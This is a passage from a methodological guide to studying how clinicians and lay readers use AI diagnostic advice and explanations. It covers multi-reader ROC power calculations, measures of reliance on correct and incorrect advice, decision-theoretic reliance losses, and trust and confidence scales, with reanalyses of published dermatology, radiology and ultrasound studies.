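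The same program should also run with the average explanation effect set to zero. About 5% of the results should then be significant, and a much higher share means that the analysis is too lenient. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, notes that the usual simulations of radiology studies give two tests the same average performance but let them differ in other ways, and shows how to simulate tests that are identical in every respect. For explanations, the more demanding check keeps the average at zero but lets the effect vary between images, because that variation is what makes reader averages misleading.

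### The method radiologists use

Radiologists have their own method for the same problem, which Obuchowski and Rockette introduced in 1995 and Hillis and others later improved. It usually measures performance by the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve.

To draw the curve, researchers need each reader to rate how likely each image is to show disease. For each cut-off, from strict to lenient, they count every rating above it as a diagnosis of disease and plot the share of diseased cases caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen nevus, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

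The lay readers improved on nevi but not on melanomas. They may have become better at telling the two apart, or the change may partly be that they were less inclined to answer "melanoma". Accuracy mixes these two effects together, and the area under the ROC curve would help to distinguish them. This area could be calculated from the lay readers' diagnoses and confidence ratings, but it does not suit the physicians' open-ended task.

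In the standard design, *r* readers all judge the same cases under two conditions, such as advice with and without an explanation. Each reader's measured area differs from their true one, partly because of which cases happened to be in the study. These errors are related, because everyone judged the same cases. The variance of the difference between the two average areas, which follows from the power formula in Hillis and Schartz, is:

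variance = (2/*r*) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (*r* − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Here σ²_TR measures how much readers differ in their response to the two conditions, and σ²_ε is the variance of the error in one reader's area. The three covariances measure how far errors move together:

- Cov₁ is for the same reader in different conditions. It reduces the variance, because a reader who gets an easy set of cases benefits in both conditions.
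- Cov₂ is for different readers in the same condition.
- Cov₃ is for different readers in different conditions.

As the number of readers grows, every term except 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃) approaches zero. Only adding cases reduces this remaining term, which corresponds to the variation in explanation effects between images. If an explanation misleads everyone about the same mole, readers who see it make related errors that readers without it do not share, so Cov₂ exceeds Cov₃.

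Hillis and Schartz expect the difference between Cov₂ and Cov₃ to be close to zero when two tests are very similar. A team studying explanations should not assume this, even if both tests display the same image, because an explanation can push all its readers in one direction.

The worked example uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI scan from 114 patients. To detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve with 80% power, a similar study would need 213 cases with five readers, 170 with six or 148 with seven. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. The example's variances also imply that no number of readers would be enough with fewer than about 75 cases.

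Those figures apply to a paired design, in which every reader works under both conditions. If each reader works under only one, a study with 135 cases needs ten readers per condition, or 20 in all. The paired design needs eight readers for almost the same number of cases.

With this method, researchers can also treat the readers or the cases as fixed, so the conclusions apply only to those in the study. With seven readers and 148 cases, power rises from 80% to 90% if the readers are fixed and to 95% if the cases are. Hillis and Schartz ask researchers to state which choice they made and why, because the gain in power comes from answering a narrower question.

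Teams can combine this radiology method with a mixed model. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 reader study, used Obuchowski and Rockette's method for the ROC area and mixed models for accuracy. It found a modest improvement in area and no significant change in accuracy. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, a study of AI support in stroke, used the radiology method for the area but a Mann–Whitney test for percentage accuracy. That test compares two sets of scores without accounting for the cases that readers share, so its accuracy results are harder to extend to new patients.

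Hillis and Schartz's free program calculates sample sizes for five designs. Researchers can analyse the decisions with the R packages MRMCaov and RJafroc, or with the US Food and Drug Administration's iMRMC, which uses a related method.

### Planning a study of 30 readers

The registered plan for AI-REACT, a study of AI support for reading head CT scans, has 30 readers and 135 scans. The planners calculated that this would give 80% power to detect a 5-point difference. Anyone can check such a plan by putting its numbers into the formula. The table does this with the variances from the MRI example because they are published in full.

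| Readers | Scans | Detectable difference in ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 135 | 4.4 points |
| 30 | 135 | 4.1 points |
| 60 | 135 | 3.9 points |
| Unlimited | 135 | 3.7 points |
| 30 | 270 | 3.0 points |

The AI-REACT team apparently allowed for more variation than the MRI study found, since it expected to detect a difference of 5 points rather than 4.1. If the variation is split between readers and cases in a similar way, however, doubling the scans would increase power a lot, while doubling the readers would hardly increase it. AI-REACT compares reading with and without AI, so a study of explanations, which usually have smaller effects, would probably need more readers and more scans.

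A formal power calculation can still be based on too large an effect. *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians*, a study of software for assessing strokes on brain scans, planned for ten readers and 54 cases, which gave 80% power to detect a difference of 9.5 points. The study would probably have missed a gain of 5 points, which could be useful to patients.

Chanda and colleagues also arrived at the number 30 in their melanoma study, but by a much weaker argument. They set a minimum of 30 readers based on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. The theorem can justify using a test that assumes a bell curve, but it does not account for images or show how small an effect the test can find. With 30 readers in each group and the design of the lay skin study, the detectable difference would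 be about 12 points under the illustrative variances. The study would therefore miss most effects of realistic size, even if the averages followed a bell curve.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For an explanation study, the plan should name one main comparison, the outcome, the full model with its random effects, and what the team will do if the model cannot be fitted. It should also include the simulation code, because the team must specify its analysis in detail to write code that runs.

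The skin study shows why the exact measure matters. Xu and colleagues found that, among lay readers, text explanations widened the difference between right and wrong advice more than the bare prediction did. They give two estimates of the extra widening, 11.3 points (p = 0.032) and 4.8 points (p = 0.035). Readers cannot tell from the labels, which describe nearly the same quantity, why one estimate is more than twice the other. A plan containing the formula would have settled which estimate counted.

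A plan also limits the number of comparisons, and so the risk of a false positive. Xu's team compared text with heat maps and with similar images, separately for right and wrong advice and for good and poor explanations. Three of the resulting eight comparisons among lay readers had p-values below 0.05. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 34%.

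*Holm's method* corrects for this by requiring the smallest of eight p-values to be below 0.05/8 (about 0.006), the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. The smallest p-value in the supplementary table is 0.020, for the advantage of poor text over poor heat maps when the AI was right, so none of the eight passes. The main text gives 0.002 for the same comparison, which would pass. The evidence that lay readers are especially receptive to poor text therefore depends on which figure is correct. Researchers can still report unplanned comparisons if they label them as exploratory.

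Non-significant results need as much care as significant ones. Xu's team found no significant difference between text and the other kinds of support when the AI misled physicians, and took this as further evidence of resilience. But the 95% confidence interval for text compared with the prediction alone runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better, so both a serious harm and a large benefit remain possible. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting such an interval instead of only stating whether a test was significant.

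To show that an explanation is safe, a team should run a *non-inferiority test*. The team decides beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, say 5 points on wrong-advice images, and claims safety only if the whole confidence interval lies above −5. If text made no difference, an 80% chance of passing would require a standard error of about 1.8 points. The physicians' standard error was 6.2, so the study would have needed about 12 times as many physicians, before allowing for variation between images.

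## Measuring reliance on correct and incorrect advice

Most measures of reliance compare a reader's final diagnosis with the one they gave before seeing the advice, so they need a human-first design.

### Five measures applied to eight decisions

The table shows invented data for one reader and eight moles. The reader estimates the chance that each mole is melanoma, from 0 to 100, before and after the advice. An estimate above 50 counts as a diagnosis of melanoma.

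| Mole | Truth | First estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Melanoma | 70 | 90 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Nevus | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | Melanoma | 40 | 80 | 70 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Nevus | 70 | 20 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Nevus | 65 | 15 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Nevus | 30 | 80 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Melanoma | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 8 | Melanoma | 40 | 20 | 30 | 0.50 |

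The AI is right about moles 1 to 5 and wrong about moles 6 to 8. The reader's initial diagnosis matches the AI's for moles 1, 2 and 8.

*Agreement* is the share of final diagnoses that match the AI's. Here they match on every mole except 4 and 7:

agreement = matching final diagnoses / all decisions = 6/8 = 75%

The *switching rate* covers only the five moles on which the reader and the AI first disagreed. The reader changed to the AI's diagnosis on moles 3, 5 and 6:

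switching rate = changes to the AI's diagnosis / initial disagreements = 3/5 = 60%

Some papers divide by all decisions instead, which would give 3/8, or 38%.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the disagreements according to who was right:

relative AI reliance = wrong first diagnoses corrected after right advice / all wrong first diagnoses that met right advice = 2/3 = 67%

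relative self-reliance = right first diagnoses kept against wrong advice / all right first diagnoses that met wrong advice = 1/2 = 50%

*Weight of advice* suits numerical estimates, because it measures how far the reader moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For mole 3 this is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the reader did not change their estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. The average over the eight moles is 0.38. The measure becomes unstable when the reader's initial estimate is close to the AI's. Someone who moves from 78 to 84 after seeing an estimate of 80 scores 3, and someone who starts at exactly 80 has no score. Researchers usually cap extreme values, and they should state the cap in advance.

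Papers also define "over-reliance" differently, so each paper's definition needs checking. An older definition counts every final diagnosis that matches wrong advice. By that definition, the reader over-relied on moles 6 and 8, two of the three moles with wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases like mole 8, where the reader had already made the mistake before seeing the AI's advice, so by their definition the reader over-relied on one mole out of two. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older definition and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition. The other two used a scheme that names all eight combinations of first diagnosis, advice and final diagnosis. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), that scheme expresses the AI's influence in odds ratios, so its results are not directly comparable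 with percentages.

### Agreement rises with skill

A skilled reader agrees with a good AI most of the time without looking at it. In a task with two options, suppose a reader ignores the AI and is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated. Then:

agreement = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

Readers who don't rely on an AI at all will still often agree with it. If the AI is right on 83.3% of images, a reader who guesses will agree with it 50% of the time, one who is right on 70% of images will agree 63% of the time, and one who is right on 90% will agree 77% of the time.

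Reporting agreement separately for correct and incorrect advice does not show whether readers relied on the advice. A reader who never reads the AI's advice and is right on 90% of images agrees with 90% of the correct advice and only 10% of the incorrect advice, which looks like excellent judgement of the AI.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance avoid this, but they are informative only as a pair. A reader who never switches has perfect self-reliance and no AI reliance. A reader who switches at random on 30% of disagreements scores 30% and 70%. To see whether readers can tell good advice from bad, researchers should compare how often they switch to right advice with how often they switch to wrong advice:

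selectivity = relative AI reliance − (100% − relative self-reliance)

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5% (p = 0.54). Participants without explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the 71.9% self-reliance as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice.

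Selectivity was 8.3 points with explanations and 1.5 without. A rough calculation from the published figures gives this difference a p-value of about 0.27. Comparing selectivity is the direct test of whether the explanations did more than increase reliance in general. Schemmer and colleagues argue that they did, because self-reliance did not fall significantly, but a non-significant fall is weak evidence of no fall.

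*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a later test of that kind. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effects on whether people followed correct and incorrect advice did not detectably differ (p = 0.387), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

### What 223 dermatologists did with advice

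*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) reports the same measures for 223 dermatologists, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw a simulated AI's position beside their own and could move their slider. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 images, and the instructions gave its accuracy as 80%. The AI offered no explanations, so the study measures reliance on advice alone.

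The paper gives counts for all 5,352 decisions, which is unusually helpful because anyone can recalculate the results.

| Before the advice | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right, AI right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Reader wrong, AI right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Reader right, AI wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Reader wrong, AI wrong | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists rarely changed their minds. Relative AI reliance was 10.0% (139/1,384) and relative self-reliance was 85.6% (487/569). Their accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage point, from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas copying the AI would have given them 79.2%. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained 0.7 points and the others gained 1.1, but the difference was not significant.

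The counts also show that agreement with the AI can overstate reliance on it. The dermatologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on about 67% of images, but their first diagnoses, made before they saw any advice, had already matched on about 64%.

Küper concludes that the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, because their average weight of advice was higher when the AI was right (p < 0.001). But when they disagreed with the AI, they changed to a wrong answer more often (14.4% of the time) than to a right one (10.0%), so their selectivity was −4.4 points.

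Weight of advice may be misleading because it includes images on which the reader and the AI already agreed. These made up 67% of the images with correct advice but only 49% of those with incorrect advice. A reader who moves from 75 to the AI's 80 scores a full 1 for a small change, so frequent agreement can raise the average.

The switching figures depend on the scoring rule, which counted any answer from 41 to 60 as wrong. For a malignant lesion, only answers above 60 were correct, so a reader at 65 would lose a correct answer by moving five points towards wrong advice, while a reader at 35 would have to move 26 points towards correct advice to gain one. The study therefore does not establish whether these dermatologists could tell good advice from bad.

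The images with wrong advice were also harder, since unaided accuracy was 51% on them and 67% on the rest. Küper chose these images at random, but there were only five, so chance can easily produce a difference of that size. The average dermatologist had between two and three decisions that counted towards relative self-reliance, which is too few to measure it for an individual.

### How to check a reported effect size

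Küper gives the improvement in accuracy as t = 3.3 with a Cohen's d of 4.5. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally large. When the same people provide both scores, it follows directly from the t statistic and the number of people:

*d* = *t* / √*n* = 3.3 / √223 = 0.22

An effect size of 4.5 would require a t of about 67 and would mean that practically every dermatologist had improved, whereas some got worse. The paper gives the standard deviation of the change as 4.5 percentage points, so it probably reported that number as the effect size by mistake. Dividing the average gain by the standard deviation (1.0/4.5) again gives 0.22.

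The same slip seems to affect other results. For the comparison of early-career and established dermatologists, the paper prints a d of 8.7 beside a t of −0.5, which implies an effect below 0.1 in size. It also states that self-reported trust explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but the accompanying F statistic implies about 6%:

variance explained = *F* / (*F* + residual degrees of freedom) = 13.9 / (13.9 + 222) = 5.9%

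The square root of 5.9% is 24%, so the paper appears to have printed the correlation instead of its square. These errors don't change the direction or significance of the results, but a reviewer who copied the 4.5 into a meta-analysis would greatly overstate a small benefit.

### The "deferential reader" label

Xu and colleagues called readers deferential if they got every wrong-advice image wrong, however often they switched. A reader who ignores the AI can do that too, with a probability that depends on their accuracy *p* and the number of wrong-advice images *k*:

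chance of the label without deferring = (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Each lay reader saw two such images. A lay reader who is right 70% of the time and ignores the AI has a 0.3² = 9% chance of getting both wrong and so receiving the label. With two images, the chance is 0.885² = 78% for a physician of average accuracy, so among physicians the label mostly identifies people who found the task hard.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead, because deferential lay readers were 6.7 points less accurate unaided than the others. The deferential label may itself produce part of this gap, and the size of that part can be estimated. Unaided accuracy appears to include the two images that determine the label, and many readers who finished with a wrong answer on those images had also started with one.

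Suppose all lay readers were equally skilled and equally inclined to follow the AI, each getting 70% of images right unaided and keeping a correct answer three times in four when the AI's advice was wrong. Chance alone would give 23% of them the label. These readers would average 64.5% unaided and the others 71.6%. That 7.1-point difference is slightly larger than the observed gap.

Real readers probably vary more than this, because about 42% of them got the label. If all readers were equally skilled, but a quarter always followed the AI and the rest never did, the gap would be 3.6 points. So at least half of the reported gap, and possibly all of it, could arise even if skill and deference were unrelated.

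The physicians' adjusted gap was 19.4 points. Equally skilled physicians who all ignored the AI would still show a gap of about 9 points, and differences in skill would widen it. Weaker readers may well be easier to mislead, but the label is not enough to establish this.

The label is more useful for comparing randomly assigned groups, such as human-first and AI-first readers. Both groups have the same chance of receiving the label through lack of skill, so a difference between them suggests a difference in reliance. To test whether the label is linked to skill, researchers should measure each reader's skill on separate unaided images and compare it with their switching rate. Xu and colleagues' human-first data include the switches, but with 12 images per reader, each person has only a few disagreements with the AI.

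### Comparing readers with the best possible use of the advice

A reader could score perfectly on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures only by knowing in every case whether the AI was right. A sensible reader will sometimes follow wrong advice because it seemed more likely to be right than their own answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable the person and the AI are on each kind of case, and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's.

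In a hypothetical test, a reader and the AI disagree on 100 moles. Each mole has two possible diagnoses, so either the reader or the AI is right each time. The AI is right on 48 of the 60 sharp photographs but only 12 of the 40 blurred ones.

| Strategy | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Follow the AI on sharp photographs only (the ideal) | 76 |
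| Follow the AI on 50 moles, all of them sharp | 70 |
| Follow the AI on 50 moles, regardless of sharpness | 50 |

Suppose the real reader does what the last row describes and gets 50 right, 26 fewer than the ideal. The row above it shows that someone who followed the AI equally often, but on the best possible moles, would get 70 right. The drop from 76 to 70 is the *reliance loss*, caused by following the AI too rarely. The drop from 70 to 50 is the *discrimination loss*, caused by following it on the wrong moles. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 16, the ideal strategy's advantage over always following the AI, to compare different tasks.

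The ideal reader in this example still follows wrong advice on 12 moles, which would count as over-reliance under a case-by-case definition. Guo and colleagues use the term only for people who follow the AI on a larger share of disagreements than the ideal reader would.

The distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted published work. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from a law-school admission test, explanations had appeared to cause over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped much less than showing them when it was likely to fail. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered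 before seeing the advice came closer to the ideal level of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the advice.

Küper's counts allow a rough version of the same analysis. An ideal reader who always knew whether to believe the AI or the dermatologist would have been right on 89.8% of images. With only the 221 switches the dermatologists made, that reader would have reached 68.1%. The dermatologists reached 64.9%, so too little reliance accounts for about 22 of the 25 percentage points between them and the ideal reader. Nobody could judge every case perfectly, but the conclusion also holds for an ideal reader who cannot tell which of the two to believe. That reader would follow the AI every time and score 79.2%, and almost all of the shortfall would again come from switching too rarely.

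By this standard, even Xu and colleagues' lay readers relied on the AI too little overall, since always copying its answer would have made them 7.5 points more accurate. The text explanations may still have made them too willing to accept the AI's mistakes. The standard also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally serious. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs instead of counting errors, so a team using their method can give a missed melanoma more weight.

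The approach assumes that the final answer is either the reader's or the AI's, which does not fit physicians who list three diseases or settle on a new one. The ideal reader's performance is also difficult to estimate when every photograph is different. Treating each photograph as unique lets the ideal reader memorize the right answer, which makes real people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues check their results by grouping similar cases, which tends to underestimate what an ideal reader could achieve.

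### What an explanation could add

Later work has turned from how people use advice to what information it contains. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information the AI's decisions contain that people's decisions do not, and the reverse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value of the AI's output to someone who uses it perfectly from the smaller benefit people get when they give it too much or too little weight. An AI that scores higher on its own may add little if its output mostly contains information the reader already has.

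Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this reasoning to explanations. They prove that an explanation computed from an image and a prediction cannot help an ideal reader who already has both, because it adds no information. Any benefit to real people must come from helping them use information they already had but missed. To estimate the most that any explanation could help, researchers can compare people's unaided decisions with the best decisions possible from the same images.

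Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested the idea on two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly unaided. Highlighting the influential words raised accuracy by 10 points over showing the prediction alone. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (95% CI 3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the average effects of explanations on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Those explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already captured. The researchers recommend running a pilot without explanations to find out what readers miss, then choosing an explanation that supplies it.

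## Measuring trust and confidence

Researchers usually have to measure trust and confidence by asking readers, and the wording and timing of the questions affect what the answers mean. Trust concerns the AI, while confidence is how sure readers are of their own diagnoses, so an explanation can raise one without raising the other.

### What a trust questionnaire asks

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements, such as "I am confident in the system", express trust, and five, such as "The system is deceptive", express distrust. Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

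Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this practice on 1,485 people. Each watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, where one system worked well and the other made obvious mistakes. Average trust in the chatbot on the scale was 4.57 when its answers were right and 2.00 when it made mistakes such as calling the sky brown. But trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found, and a statistical model that separated them fitted the answers better. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

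The case for scoring trust and distrust separately is not conclusive. Even the better model did not meet one of the usual standards for fit, and people may respond differently to negative statements just because of the wording. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two clusters of answers but considered them consistent enough to average. Reporting both scores is still safer because readers can combine them later. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell by 0.3 points after explanations, while agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose by 0.6 (p = 0.084). Neither change was significant, but asking only about trust would have missed the larger one.

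A newer scale is designed for lay people who get health advice from an AI. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, had a language model generate 60 statements about a single piece of advice, then used software and expert ratings to choose ten, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice". They tested the statements with 385 people in the UK, who read about a patient's symptoms and chose emergency care, an ordinary appointment or self-care, then read the AI's advice and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, trust on the new scale correlated at 0.35 with switching to the advised option, compared with 0.24 for the older scale.

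By a rough calculation, the difference between those correlations has a p-value of about 0.09, so the new scale's advantage is not yet established. People also rated their trust after making their final choice, and some may have adjusted the rating to fit it. Squaring the correlations shows that trust ratings on the new scale explained only about 12% of the variation in switching, and those on the old scale 6%. When McGrath and colleagues instead asked people whether they intended to use an AI described in a short story, models that included trust explained at least 70% of the variation, so stated intentions appear to be a poor substitute for decisions.

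Trust is harder to compare between lay people and clinicians than between study arms within one group, because lay people and clinicians may understand the same questionnaire statement differently. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found this problem between nationalities. The statements related to trust in a similar way in each national group, but people of different nationalities with the same level of trust rated some statements differently. A doctor may have a stricter idea of "reliable" than a patient, so a lower score from the doctor would not necessarily mean less trust.

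### One question or several

A single question, such as "How much do you trust the AI?", takes a few seconds to answer but gives a noisier measurement. If *k* statements correlate with one another at *r* on average, the share of variation in their combined score that is not noise is roughly:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The five trust statements in Kopka and colleagues' scale correlate with one another at 0.75, which gives a reliability of 0.94 for all five together and 0.75 for any one alone. Using a single statement therefore adds noise, but this is tolerable in an average over many readers. The bigger drawback of a single statement is that researchers cannot check from one answer whether people understood the question as intended.

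Short validated scales are a good compromise. McGrath and colleagues reduced the 12 statements to three: "I am confident in", "I can trust" and "is reliable", each completed with the name of the system. These three don't cover distrust, but a four-statement version by Kopka and colleagues has two on trust and two on distrust.

Changing a scale's wording can change what it measures. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) replaced "system" with "explanation", which produced statements such as "This explanation is misleading". These statements measure satisfaction with the explanation, which can differ sharply from trust in the AI. For example, an explanation that reveals a bad prediction deserves a high rating even though the prediction deserves a low one. The review *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a more extreme mismatch, in which the statements on a scale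 for trust in medical diagnostic instruments were about the healthcare provider.

### Ratings after each image and at the end

Trust ratings collected after each image, unlike a single rating at the end of a session, can show whether readers trusted the AI more when it was right. But they also reflect whether the reader agreed with the AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues asked clinicians to rate their trust in each AI decision from 1 to 10. The average was 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the AI and 4.80 when they disagreed. Anyone who thinks a mole is harmless will give a low rating to an AI that calls it a melanoma, so much of the variation in these ratings duplicates information already in the diagnoses.

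Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a similar overlap. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images, first alone and then in four stages with an AI. Later stages added the AI's probabilities and marked the suspected tumour. After each AI-supported image, the clinicians rated their trust in the AI and their agreement with its suggestion. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, trust was 0.16 points lower than when the AI showed no probability (p = 0.023), and agreement was 0.19 points lower. When it was 90% or more, trust was 0.10 points higher and agreement 0.11 points higher, but neither increase was significant.

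In their abstract, Rezaeian and colleagues nevertheless state that high AI confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance that reduced accuracy. The accuracy claim probably rests on a misprint in the results table, which gives p = 0.020 for a drop of 1.5 points when the AI was confident and p = 0.675 for a drop of 8.7 points when it was not. Swapping the two p-values would make the estimates about equally precise, as they are for trust. If the p-values were indeed switched, the study found lower accuracy when the AI was unsure, perhaps because those images were harder.

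When there are only two possible diagnoses, researchers can work out how much a reader trusts each AI prediction from the reader's final answer, without interrupting to ask. A reader whose final answer is "melanoma, 80%" must think the AI has an 80% chance of being right if it predicted melanoma, and a 20% chance if it predicted nevus. Tasks with many possible diagnoses still need a separate question, such as "How likely is the AI to be right about this image?"

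### Are readers surer when they are right?

A reader's confidence is well *calibrated* if it matches their accuracy. For example, about 80% of the diagnoses they give with 80% confidence are right. The table shows three invented readers, who each diagnose 70 of 100 moles correctly.

| Reader | Stated confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Confidence when right minus when wrong | Brier score |
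|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every mole | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 50 moles (45 right), 50% on the rest (25 right) | 0 | 19 points | 0.17 |
| C | 90% on every mole | 20 points | 0 | 0.25 |

Readers A and B are both calibrated, but only B's confidence helps identify the diagnoses that need a second opinion. Reader C is overconfident. The *Brier score* combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a right diagnosis, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

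An explanation that made reader A respond like reader C would raise the reader's average confidence by 20 points but make that confidence less useful. This would look like a benefit in a study that reported only average confidence.

Readers should state their confidence as a percentage so that researchers can compare it with the percentage of diagnoses they get right and detect overconfidence. A rating such as 8 out of 10 doesn't allow that comparison, but researchers can still check whether ratings are higher for correct diagnoses. They should do this within each reader and then average the results, because people use rating scales differently. A correlation across readers, like the one Xu and colleagues apparently calculated for physicians, shows whether more confident people are more accurate, but not whether each person is more confident when right.

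### Two studies of clinicians

Chanda's team and Nicolson's both took clinicians through three stages, with no AI, then predictions, then predictions with explanations.

| | Chanda and colleagues | Nicolson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 116, nearly all dermatologists | 10, nine of them sonographers |
| Task | Melanoma or nevus, 15 images per stage | Age of a pregnancy, 65 images per stage |
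| Explanation | Named features outlined on the mole, with the strength of the evidence | Heat maps and similar parts of training images |
| Performance in the three stages | 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2% balanced accuracy | 23.5, 15.7 and 14.3 days' average error |
| Agreement with the AI, before and after explanations | 77.1% and 79.5% | 70% and 73% |
| Trust, before and after explanations | About 6.7 and 7.0 out of 10 | 3.3 and 3.0 out of 5 |
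| Confidence, before and after explanations | About 7.5 and 7.8 out of 10 | 3.33 and 3.39 out of 5 |

In both studies, predictions clearly improved performance, and explanations added little improvement distinguishable from chance. The stages ran in a fixed order, so practice may also have contributed to the changes in the last stage.

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%. The average ratings in the table, calculated from their published results, rose by only about 3.5% each. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change on each image, a method that exaggerates increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average percentage change is +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

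Both increases have p-values below 0.0001, but the tests treated 1,714 pairs of ratings as independent even though they came from 116 people. A clinician who comes to trust the AI will raise many ratings at once, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

The extra trust did not clearly help the clinicians. Their accuracy rose by 0.9 points (p = 0.34), which surprised Chanda's team. Their agreement with the AI rose by 2.4 points overall (p = 0.009) and by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong (95% CI −1.2 to 10.9). A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found the 2.8-point gain in accuracy described earlier, so such explanations may have a modest benefit that the first study did not detect.

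Nicolson and colleagues had far fewer readers, which limits what the study can show about explanations. The published p-value of 0.6 for the drop in error comes from an *unpaired* test, which treats the two stages as if different people had taken part. Since the same ten people took part in both, a *paired* test on each person's change is more precise. Six improved, by between 0.2 and 7.1 days, and four got worse, by between 0.4 and 4.6 days. The average change was −1.4 days with a standard deviation of 4.3, so:

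standard error = 4.3 / √10 = 1.4 days

The unpaired test implies a standard error of 2.5 days. A paired test lowers the p-value to about 0.35, which doesn't change the conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the size and direction of the effect remain uncertain. With ten readers who vary this much, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the true average improvement were about 4.3 days, three times what this study found.

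Ten readers are also too few to show which clinicians benefit from explanations. If errors on single images varied by about 14 days, as the model's did, chance could make the change in each clinician's error vary by up to 2.5 days. The explanations may have misled a clinician whose error grew by 4.6 days, or the increase may have been due to chance.

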